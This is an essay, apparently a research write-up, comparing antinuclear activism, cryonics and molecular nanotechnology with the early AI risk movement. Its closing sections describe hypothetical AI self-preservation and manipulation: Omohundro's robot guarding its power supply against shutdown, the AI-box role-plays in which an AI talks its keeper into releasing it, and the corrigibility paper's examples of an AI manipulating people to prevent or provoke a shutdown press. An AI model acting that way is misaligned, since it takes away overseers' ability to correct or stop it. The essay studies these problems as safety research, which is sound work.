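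The Plowshares activists were the movement's radicals. In September 1980 eight of them, including the brothers Daniel and Philip Berrigan, entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania and hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles. The Reagan officials quoted in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* talk about the Freeze and the huge demonstrations in Western Europe, but none of them mentions Plowshares. Plowshares may still have had an effect, but these quotes give little support to the idea that its activists made the Freeze look moderate to the White House.

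The officials remembered the Freeze as a threat to the administration's election prospects and budgets. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, feared that it would cost the administration votes in 1984 and congressional support for new weapons. He told officials from several agencies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Congress was already resisting, and eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration had proposed.

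Reagan also began to talk differently. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. That July the conservative activist Terry Dolan complained that the peace movement "has co-opted the administration". Dolan was exaggerating to put pressure on the White House, but his complaint is useful evidence because he made it at the time and opposed the movement.

The clearest case of protest affecting policy is the "zero option". In November 1981, partly to calm the public, Reagan offered to cancel the new American missiles planned for Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own intermediate-range missiles. An assistant secretary of state joked to a European campaigner that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Some officials later said they had made the offer expecting a refusal, while others denied it. When Gorbachev was ready to accept in 1987, Secretary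 of State George Shultz thought going back on the offer would be "political dynamite". The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December.

George H. W. Bush gave a different explanation in 1992. He said that the administration had not listened to the Freeze movement and that "peace through strength" had worked. Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American military power had intimidated them.

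### A private channel to Moscow

Soviet leaders did not face competitive elections, so Western activists had to influence them by other means. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study how networks of scientists, doctors and other citizens influenced them. He concluded that these networks sometimes played a crucial role because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. In a review of the book, Herbert Abrams (2001) adds that their credibility got them a hearing. Abrams had helped to lead the physicians' movement and was not a neutral judge, but his point fits what happened with the physicists.

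In March 1983 Reagan proposed a space-based missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov then organized a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote an open letter to scientists in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists replied, and the two groups began visiting each other. Velikhov traveled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became one of his close advisers. The Americans hadn't planned on this connection to Gorbachev. Frank von Hippel, who chaired the federation, says in Kurokawa and von Hippel's *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) that they hoped their Soviet contacts were influential but did not know whether they were, and that they had never heard of Gorbachev.

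Gorbachev's first initiative on nuclear arms was to stop Soviet tests in August 1985. A private American group, the Center for Defense Information, had proposed a worldwide test ban to Reagan, whose administration turned it down at the end of 1984. The group then wrote to the Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, it heard nothing until April 1985, a few weeks after Chernenko died and Gorbachev replaced him. The Soviet news agency Tass said that Moscow was acting at the group's urging. But Tass had reason to flatter American activists, and the timing suggests that the change of leader mattered more than the letter.

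The case that outsiders influenced the extensions of the halt is more convincing. The United States refused to join, so each extension held back the Soviet weapons program while American tests continued. Lown pressed Gorbachev in person to continue the halt, according to the foreword to Lown's *Prescription for Survival*. In July 1986 scientists from 35 countries handed Gorbachev an appeal for a test ban, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control*. The next month he extended the halt until January 1, the newspaper also reported, and it lasted until February 1987. Evangelista, as quoted by Zubok, credits the disarmament movement with the original idea and especially with the decision to continue without the Americans.

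Washington objected that it could not verify a test ban, so the scientists set out to show that it could. A seismometer may fail to pick out a small explosion if an earthquake is shaking the ground at the same time. In 1979 a Norwegian station recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at once. The earthquake dominated the signal between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but the test stood out clearly between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Instruments that recorded higher frequencies could therefore help detect small tests.

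In July 1986 American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, began setting up three stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel and colleagues say that the Soviet Union's openness to the stations had a dramatic effect in the House of Representatives, which voted in August to halt American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate took another six years to support a halt. The stations weakened the technical objection, but this was not enough to end American testing.

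Evidence suggests that private arguments about SDI reached Gorbachev. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, told the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov that the program would collapse under its own weight. According to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, the KGB recorded the conversation and someone translated it for Gorbachev. This doesn't show that Stone's argument changed Gorbachev's mind.

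In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on intermediate-range missiles must also limit SDI. Wittner says antinuclear activists had advised this. According to notes from a Politburo meeting that month, Gorbachev called the change "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The protests seem to have created a Western audience worth winning over, and scientists gave him proposals to present to it.

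Zubok gives more weight to Gorbachev's own plans. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet economy, which he could not do while paying for an arms race. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 also made him more concerned about nuclear danger. Zubok also thinks that Soviet contacts with Western activists were partly manipulative. But he counts the Freeze movement among Western scientists as one of the outside influences on Gorbachev, so he and Evangelista disagree mainly about how much the movement mattered.

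### Separating the explanations

In a talk summarized by the Wilson Center, Wittner made the much broader claim that each of three waves of antinuclear activism led directly to changes in government policy. Several events taken together, including one that went badly for the movement, give a better idea of what protest could do.

| Event | Western protest | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 halt in testing | Growing | Soviet calls for a ban |
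| 1961 return to testing | Strong | Soviet decision to resume |
| 1963 test ban treaty | Strong | Missile crisis, Kennedy's views, no inspections needed |
| 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Weak | Better superpower relations, scientists' advice |
| 1985 Soviet halt in testing | Strong | New Soviet leader |
| 1987 missile treaty | Past its peak | New Soviet leader, Soviet acceptance of inspections |

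Protest was strong when testing resumed in 1961, so it was not enough by itself, and it may not always have been necessary. The superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972, when the mass movement was weak. Evangelista traces that treaty partly to discussions in which scientists helped both sides see that missile defenses could speed up the arms race. This is the closest nuclear example of experts succeeding without mass protest, though SANE had begun campaigning against missile defenses in 1969.

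Private records from before and after a decision could distinguish between the explanations better than memoirs. Records showing that a leader opposed a measure on military grounds and then accepted it because of public opinion would support Wittner. Dulles's warning comes close to such evidence for 1958. The 1987 Politburo notes are more ambiguous, since Gorbachev may have cited public opinion to persuade colleagues to accept a policy he already wanted. If verification had been the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have accepted bans soon after monitoring improved. The six-year delay in the Senate suggests that verification was often an excuse.

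Soviet politics may have made the scientists' influence possible, rather than being an alternative explanation to it. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that after 1989 activists were freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted. Under the old system, they had needed to reach very few people, and a leader who agreed could impose the policy on everyone else.

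### How AI risk differs

Campaigners against nuclear weapons didn't have to persuade anyone that the weapons could destroy a city, while the early AI risk subculture had to argue that machines nobody had built posed a danger at all.

The test ban movement could also point to measurements of fallout. A skeptic could check the strontium-90 in a child's tooth without accepting any theory about how the Cold War would end. AI risk had no comparable measurement in the early 2000s, so the subculture had to rely on arguments about the future. In this respect AI risk was more like nuclear war than nuclear testing. The campaign against fallout won a treaty within nine years of the 1954 tests, but the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons has still not succeeded.

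The largest difference between the nuclear and AI cases is who started the campaigning. Einstein, Pauling and the physicists at Pugwash had scientific standing before SANE existed, and activists could draw on it. For AI risk, the subculture came first and most of the prominent academics joined later. The nuclear campaigns therefore show how crowds and well-placed organizers can help established scientists, but not whether people without credentials can make a strange idea respectable enough for scientists to adopt.

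## When has a committed subculture driven scientists away?

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology resemble AI risk more closely than nuclear disarmament does, because enthusiasts took up both ideas before most scientists in those areas were interested. Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building things by positioning molecules with atomic precision. Each idea attracted devoted supporters and plenty of press coverage, but many of the scientists whose help the supporters most needed eventually tried to exclude them from the relevant fields.

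### Boundary work

Sociologists call such efforts to mark people or claims as outside science "boundary work", a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983. Gieryn asked how scientists separate science from non-science in practice and what they gain by it, such as authority, jobs, funding and freedom from political control. Philosophers had long looked instead for a rule that separates the two.

Gieryn gives the example of the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science as practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with the work of engineers. Both descriptions were partly true, and Tyndall used the one that suited the rival he had in mind.

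Another example is phrenology, the attempt to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh considered themselves scientists, but the city's established anatomists and philosophers disagreed, and the leading phrenologist failed to win a university chair. Phrenology was wrong, but the example is still relevant because scientists can benefit from excluding the supporters of a claim they rightly reject. Evidence that scientists were protecting themselves therefore doesn't show that they were mistaken.

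### Muehlhauser's hypothesis

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggested how enthusiasts might bring this treatment on themselves. By then he had moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Open Philanthropy, a funder that supported work on AI risk. He chose his cases partly because good sources were available and partly because they resembled AI risk research as it stood in mid-2016, so some of the resemblance comes from how he selected them.

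In his account, the early advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology sought publicity before doing much technical work. This irritated scientists in the neighboring fields of cryobiology and chemistry, who thought that ideas without evidence were getting more attention than real research. Some of these scientists also assumed, wrongly, that the publicity was bringing in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by disparaging the neighboring fields. Scientists in those fields then shut them out, which cut them off from the most obvious source of recruits and grants.

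### Cryonics

Cryonics began with a popular book, Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, "amateurs and lone researchers" then took up the idea. Cryonics stayed small; Muehlhauser puts the number of people preserved since the 1960s at about 250.

Muehlhauser takes most of his details about the conflict with cryobiologists from Mike Darwin's *Cold War* (1991). Darwin was a prominent cryonicist who called himself one of the "generals" in the conflict and warned readers about his own prejudices. His evidence varies a good deal in strength.

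| Date | What cryobiologists reportedly did | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–70 | Pressed colleagues to leave a cryonics advisory board | Mainly the recollections of one board member |
| Late 1970s | Threatened a maker of storage vessels with a boycott if it kept supplying cryonicists | An unnamed manager at the company |
| 1980 | Urged a California funeral board to investigate cryonics groups and stop their activities | The letter |
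| 1982 | Let the Society for Cryobiology refuse or expel people who promoted cryonics | The bylaw |
| 1985 | Refused to publish two research abstracts by cryonicists | Board minutes |

The documents reached the public mostly through cryonicists. The blog post *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) reproduces the 1982 bylaw, but its author found the text only on the website of Alcor, a cryonics organization.

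If the boycott story is true, the boycott left cryonicists without a reliable commercial source of storage vessels for nearly a decade, and one group began building its own. The society's members approved the bylaw by an overwhelming majority.

The 1985 abstracts are the clearest case of boundary work. The experiments they described, cooling dogs and replacing their blood, did not involve cryonics. The society's president and treasurer defended the work, but the board voted ten to none, with one abstention, not to publish the abstracts. The board's recorded reason was that publication would harm the society, and the minutes don't mention any fault in the research.

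The following year Peter Mazur, one of the society's directors, explained the problem to its lawyer. Mazur thought cryonics had no scientific validity. He also worried about cryobiologists' careers, press attention, and members leaving the society. But he was not very worried about people who privately believed in cryonics and otherwise behaved like ordinary cryobiologists. The society seems to have feared public association with cryonics more than the belief itself.

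Darwin's chronology only partly fits Muehlhauser's sequence. Publicity did come first, but some early relations were friendly. In July 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the harshest critics of cryonics, gave cryonicists practical advice on freezing a patient. Another cryobiologist wrote a regular column for a cryonics newsletter. Darwin says cryonicists criticized cryobiologists only mildly until the mid-1970s and became aggressive in the mid-1980s, after the bylaw. If so, the disparagement was largely a response to exclusion. Darwin had an obvious reason to portray his own side as slow to become hostile, but his account is also the main source for the exclusion.

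Apart from any rudeness, the cryobiologists were already offended that cryonicists were freezing people. Several told the cryonicists that they would have no objection if they stopped and paid for basic research instead. The cryonicists kept freezing people. They also had little money, and in 1974 they turned down a cryobiologist's research proposal because they couldn't afford it. Ettinger and another early cryonicist believed that enough research money would have bought the cryobiologists' support, or at least their silence. AIDS researchers put up with angry activists partly because they needed patients for their trials, whereas cryonicists gave cryobiologists almost nothing in return for risking their reputations.

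The society removed the bylaw in December 2017. In its 2018 statement, the society treats preservation as a personal choice but still calls it "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

### Drexler, Smalley and molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, published a journal article on molecular engineering in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. His detailed technical treatment, *Nanosystems*, came out in 1992.

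*Engines of Creation* described "assemblers", tiny machines that would position molecules to build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler expected them to bring great wealth, much longer lives and the settlement of space. He also warned that runaway assemblers could consume the living world and leave it covered in "gray goo".

The book attracted scientists as well as driving them away. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, read it in 1991 and later said it had started his work in nanotechnology. In 1995 he gave a keynote at a conference of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. The following year he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules.

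Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced the field of nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005 using interviews, newsletters, news stories and congressional hearings. They concluded that futurists like Drexler had made officials and the public receptive to the field. Scientists then applied the word "nanotechnology" to many kinds of existing research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometers across. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program, in 2000.

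But using the word "nanotechnology" also linked the scientists to the fears associated with it. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read essay in *Wired* about the dangers of new technologies, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about nanotechnology going wrong. Smalley thought that such speculation threatened public support for the field. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were physically impossible.

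*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argued the point, with an introduction by Baum. Smalley objected that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbors. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, don't need fingers either.

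Smalley then asked how closely the assembler would resemble an enzyme. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and a machine that depended on water could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would need a chemistry that nobody had developed.

Drexler answered that his designs contained no enzymes and would instead use small conveyors and positioning devices to carry molecules to the right place and keep them away from others that might cause unwanted reactions. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that this method could reliably make more than a very short list of products.

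Their letters couldn't settle this central disagreement, because Drexler had no working assembler to back up his designs and calculations, and Smalley, though he had good reasons to expect trouble, hadn't proved that every design would fail.

The exchange was also bad-tempered. Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work. Smalley, who had recently read 30 essays by Houston school students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a blog post, reported that Drexler and his followers considered Smalley a "dinosaur" who had not kept up with the research. Muehlhauser describes this sort of disparagement, but it came two years after Smalley's attack in *Scientific American*.

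Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the debate about chemistry as part of a political struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology, with consequences for funding and legislation. Drexler's side lost that struggle. Granqvist and Laurila found futurists at congressional hearings on nanotechnology until 2003 and none in the next two years. According to Muehlhauser, the national program largely excluded Drexler and favored more feasible work in chemistry and materials science over his ideas.

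Drexler's vision may nevertheless have helped raise the program's money. The New Atlantis (2004), which was sympathetic to him, argued that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing. If so, this is an example of the positive flank effect in Gupta's table, where moderates gain and radicals lose. But nanoscale research was growing for other reasons too. In the 1980s, physicists had invented microscopes that let them see and move single atoms, and a federal program might have followed without Drexler.

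### Were the ideas simply unconvincing?

Muehlhauser acknowledges that both fields may have grown slowly only because their central claims looked infeasible. He describes his conclusions as rough impressions and is very uncertain whether the conflicts made any difference.

For cryonics, the objection is strong. TORCH's *The stakes of deathlessness* notes that current methods do irreversible damage and that nobody has a technique for revival. Even *The case for cryonics* (Moen 2015), which defends the practice, argues only that there is a "small, yet non-negligible" chance that it is feasible. A dying person may think that chance worth paying for, but a young scientist choosing a career, or an agency with many other proposals to fund, has much less reason to take it.

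Infeasibility could also explain the pattern Muehlhauser noticed. Advocates of an idea that nobody can yet test have little technical work to do, so they write for the public. Scientists who think the idea is wrong criticize it, and the advocates resent the criticism. Outreach, insults and exclusion would then appear together in slow-growing fields even if none of them slowed the growth.

The two cases are not fully independent either. Moen's argument for cryonics relies partly on future nanoscale robots to repair frozen tissue, and Drexler presented cell repair as a benefit of assemblers. Anyone who agreed with Smalley about assemblers therefore had a reason to doubt cryonics too.

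Darwin compares cryonics with research on spinal cord injuries. In the early 1970s, medical doctrine held that injured spinal cords could never regenerate. Patients' groups raised money for research anyway, and the few scientists working on the problem welcomed them, so an apparently hopeless goal does not always produce hostility. Darwin notes that the spinal cord groups only wanted research, while cryonicists were already freezing people. This difference helps explain why cryobiologists were hostile, but it doesn't show that their hostility kept cryonics small.

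Outsiders can also succeed despite annoying the professionals. In the 1960s and 1970s, theologians and philosophers took over much of American medical ethics, which irritated many doctors. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in the subject, but by 1984 about 84 percent of schools did. Muehlhauser, who studied this case more thoroughly than the other two, thinks the newcomers succeeded largely because doctors had neglected the subject. Courts and government commissions wanted advice, so the new "bioethicists" had an audience that doctors did not control. They also didn't have to prove that a new technology would work.

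### Ten technology fields

A broader comparison by Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides some evidence that scientific opposition matters. They examined ten fields that were each trying to develop a technology, and asked when each became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group. For each year, they recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as funders willing to risk failure or a prestigious advocate.

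Eight fields became self-sustaining, including AI, fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. The two that did not were atomically precise manufacturing, which is essentially Drexler's program, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a program to reverse aging. Both faced opposition from mainstream scientists and had no early prototypes. None of the eight had either problem in the year it became self-sustaining. Cryonics was not in the sample.

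Chance alone could have produced one such match fairly easily. Two fields out of ten can be chosen in 45 ways, so a factor that is missing from two fields at random has a 1 in 45 chance of picking out exactly the two failures. Snodin and Kinniment checked 29 factors. If every factor were missing from exactly two fields, and the factors were unrelated, the expected number of perfect matches would be

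29 × 1/45 ≈ 0.64,

and the chance of two or more would be about 14 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because a factor missing from any other number of fields can't produce a perfect match.

The larger problem is that the two fields scientists opposed also lacked prototypes. Scientists may have opposed them because the fields had nothing to show, in which case the comparison supports the feasibility objection as much as it supports Muehlhauser. Selection may also have shaped the result. Snodin says they probably knew of the two unsuccessful fields through futurist and related communities, which may favor ambitious ideas that mainstream scientists reject. Snodin doesn't claim to have shown causation.

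The history of DNA nanotechnology, one of the eight successes, has the same ambiguity. Ned Seeman spent about 20 years building increasingly impressive structures out of DNA, with little practical use, until other groups joined in. Seeman had structures to show other scientists, while Drexler had designs. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the difference in their reception and how much Drexler's popular book did.

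Several fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate like Smalley. Risk-tolerant funding was not enough for a field to succeed, since both unsuccessful fields had it for at least a decade.

### How early AI risk advocacy compares

Early AI risk advocates shared several traits with the cryonicists and Drexler's followers, and some of the same people were involved. Baum notes that Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, named "thinking machines" alongside replicating assemblers as basic threats to life on Earth. Drexler later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Yudkowsky urged LessWrong readers to sign up for cryonics. An AI researcher who thought cryonics was foolish could therefore have discounted AI risk by association, without considering the argument.

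| Feature | Cryonics | Molecular nanotechnology | Early AI risk advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the public before doing much technical work | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Disparaged the neighboring science | By the mid-1980s | By 2003 | Sometimes |
| Exclusion by that science | Formal rule | Loss of influence over the national program | No known formal rule |
| Warned that the technology was dangerous | No | Yes, while also promoting it | Yes |
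| Sold a service | Yes | No | No |
| Neighboring scientists were trying to build the technology | Partly, for organs | Not assemblers | Yes |

Yudkowsky's essays often criticized academic science and AI researchers, so the second trait was present to some degree. Like Drexler, the Singularity Institute warned about a technology whose developers depended on public goodwill. AI researchers had the same reason as Smalley to fear that frightening stories would make them lose support. Cryobiologists, by contrast, mostly feared that people would confuse them with cryonicists.

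The early AI risk advocates didn't charge anyone for an unproven procedure, which removed one ground for accusing them of fraud. They also gained academic allies such as Bostrom and Russell. Cryonics had scientific allies in the 1960s but lost several when those scientists' colleagues objected.

The most important difference is probably the one in the last row of the table, that AI researchers were already trying to make machines more intelligent. Chemists were not trying to build assemblers, and cryobiologists were not trying to revive the dead, so Drexler's followers and cryonicists had to persuade someone to do the work. AI researchers could doubt that more intelligent machines would arrive soon or be dangerous, but each of their own successes made it harder to doubt that the machines would arrive soon, even without persuasion from the subculture.

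This difference also makes AI risk a poor test of Muehlhauser's hypothesis. If AI researchers eventually took the danger seriously, early publicity and disparagement may have done little harm, or may have caused a long delay that progress in AI later made up for.

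## What did the subculture and the academics each contribute to AI risk before 2017?

Neither group came up with the idea that humans might lose control of intelligent machines. The online *Timeline of AI safety* lists a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that made points similar to Yudkowsky's, and a 1965 essay in which the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". These were isolated warnings, and the first organizations devoted to the problem appeared from 2000 onward.

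### The subculture's early years

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Until 2006, its official mission was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, meaning one that would be good for humanity. It gradually became a safety organization, aiming to reduce the risk from AI that wasn't Friendly.

Yudkowsky made many of the early arguments about AI risk. In three "AI box" experiments in 2002 and 2005, he played an AI that tried to talk a volunteer into releasing it from confinement, and each volunteer gave in. Role-playing games with three volunteers are weak evidence about real AI, but they challenged the common assumption that people could simply keep a dangerous AI locked up.

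In 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky's posts there became the first material for LessWrong in 2009, and LessWrong became a source of recruits. According to the Institute, many of its visiting fellows had first discovered it through the site.

LessWrong also reached people who advised donors. GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, had received several questions about whether the Singularity Institute deserved donations. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) drew its knowledge of AI risk entirely from the subculture: LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and conversations with the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

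The Institute's key funders included two rich technology investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It also had some contact with AI researchers. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had earlier won a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars from the Institute. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" Tallinn was making the case for the Institute, so he chose a favorable remark, but it suggests that Yudkowsky could persuade some specialists while irritating them.

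### Support from people with credentials

Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had been writing about AI risk almost as long as Yudkowsky. A 2003 paper by Bostrom introduced the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips, with disastrous results. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer.

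Other academics took up the subject around the same time. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and the philosopher David Chalmers wrote about the intelligence explosion in 2010. The third edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, published in December 2009, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, so Russell knew of the subculture's work several years before he warned the public about AI. The citation doesn't show that Yudkowsky convinced him, and Russell later credited Omohundro, Bostrom "and others" with explaining the problem.

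Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the argument at book length. It has three main steps:

1. The first superintelligent AI might gain enough of an advantage over everyone else to shape the future as it liked.
2. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so this AI might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and remove threats, and humans are both a potential threat and made of useful material.

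Human extinction could follow even if the AI wasn't hostile to humans. Each step of this argument is open to dispute. For example, progress might be slow enough for people to correct mistakes, or developers might build useful AI that doesn't pursue goals on its own. But critics could now respond to a detailed argument from a university professor instead of a large collection of blog posts.

Russell started speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, and wrote a newspaper article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark in April 2014. His main contribution was to present safety as a normal part of AI research. Russell, quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), wrote that the field had always assumed "the more intelligent, the better", and compared AI safety with fusion research, where researchers treat containing the reaction as one of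 their main problems. On this view, an AI researcher could work on safety without turning against AI. This framing and Russell's status both fit Frickel and Gross's theory of how new ideas take hold in a field.

Russell's status counted for less with some deep-learning researchers, who associated him with older methods. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had taken over much of AI since 2012, and its best-known researchers, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, were still playing down the danger.

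### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The two groups met in January 2015 at a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, organized by the new Future of Life Institute. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), all 11 members of the scientific organizing committee had strong conventional credentials. They included Russell, Norvig, Tegmark, the three founders of DeepMind and two former leaders of an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on long-term AI. None came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

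But the subculture was well represented among the participants. Yudkowsky, Vassar, Muehlhauser and MIRI's Nate Soares attended, and Tallinn helped pay for the event. In a session on the third day called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Tallinn, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Yudkowsky joined the panel discussion. Other sessions covered jobs, law and how to build human-level AI, so researchers had many reasons to attend besides fear of extinction.

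The organizers barred journalists and did not let anyone share a participant's remarks without permission. This probably made it easier for AI researchers to discuss the subject. An AI researcher might have been as wary of public association with MIRI as the cryobiologists were of association with cryonics.

The open letter published that month was also cautious. It called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and its signers included Russell, Norvig, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. A longer document on research priorities covered subjects such as security, software verification, law and economics. It also discussed the intelligence explosion and named MIRI's work as something researchers could extend or criticize, but it quoted an AAAI panel that had been skeptical of such an explosion happening.

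The letter was so broad that someone who wanted safer self-driving cars could sign it without thinking that AI might kill everyone. But a more specific letter would surely have attracted fewer leading researchers. Soares later called the conference the turning point when top academics began to focus on AI risk.

Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. Researchers sent in more than 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. Many applicants may have cared more about the money than the danger, but the grants gave academics a practical reason to work on safety, which the subculture had never been able to offer on this scale.

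### An example: why might an AI resist being switched off?

One argument that moved between the two groups was about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro notes that roboticists often reassure nervous visitors by saying, "We can always unplug it!" Omohundro had disputed this at a 2008 conference on general AI. In that talk, reproduced in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless someone had designed it very carefully.

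Suppose such a robot expects to win 1,000 games if it stays on, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owners will unplug it before it plays any. If it does nothing, it wins 900 games on average. If it could prevent this by guarding its power supply, but doing so meant winning five fewer games, it would win 995. A robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible would therefore guard the plug, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

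This argument is easy to follow and requires no knowledge of AI, so it could reach almost anyone, but it didn't persuade everyone. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled red-faced audience members standing up and shouting objections. Some critics thought the argument treated machines like humans or applied only to creatures that had evolved. These objections miss the point, because the robot acts on its goal alone. But the argument does assume that the robot plans ahead, understands that it could be unplugged and has some way to prevent it.

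#### "Corrigibility"

Researchers next asked how to build an AI without this incentive. In October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a new research problem called "corrigibility". A corrigible AI cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. Three MIRI researchers, Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, wrote the corrigibility paper with Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They presented it at an AAAI workshop in January 2015.

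Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an AI with a shutdown button and listed five requirements. The AI should

1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. not try to prevent people from pressing it,
3. not try to get it pressed,
4. make sure that any new systems it builds also obey the button, and
5. otherwise do its normal job.

An obvious solution is to reward the AI for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this goes wrong if the reward is too low or too high. In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10 to the AI, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. The AI can manipulate people to lower this chance to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent, but the effort reduces the value of normal operation to 9.

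| Reward for shutting down | AI leaves people alone | AI makes a press unlikely | AI makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 18 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 17.1 |

If the AI gets a reward of 2 for being shut down, it does best by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button, but if the reward is 18, it does best by provoking them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly. It leaves the decision to them only when the reward is close to what it would get by continuing to run.

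That value changes as the AI's prospects change, so the reward has to change with it. Soares and colleagues analyzed a method for this, based on earlier work by Armstrong, called "utility indifference". If someone presses the button, the AI receives its usual value for shutting down plus a correction:

correction = value expected if nobody presses − value expected from shutdown if someone does.

The AI's expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button. It will shut down when told to, and it won't accept even a small loss to change the probability of a press.

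This creates two new problems. The first concerns machines that the AI builds. Suppose it writes software to control heavy construction equipment. The AI's correction makes up for any loss from a bad shutdown, so the AI won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure the equipment also stops.

The second problem is that the AI can gain by arranging for the button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the value expected if nobody presses would be 10. The correction gives the AI that same amount after a press, so it expects 10 however the coin lands. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads any more likely.

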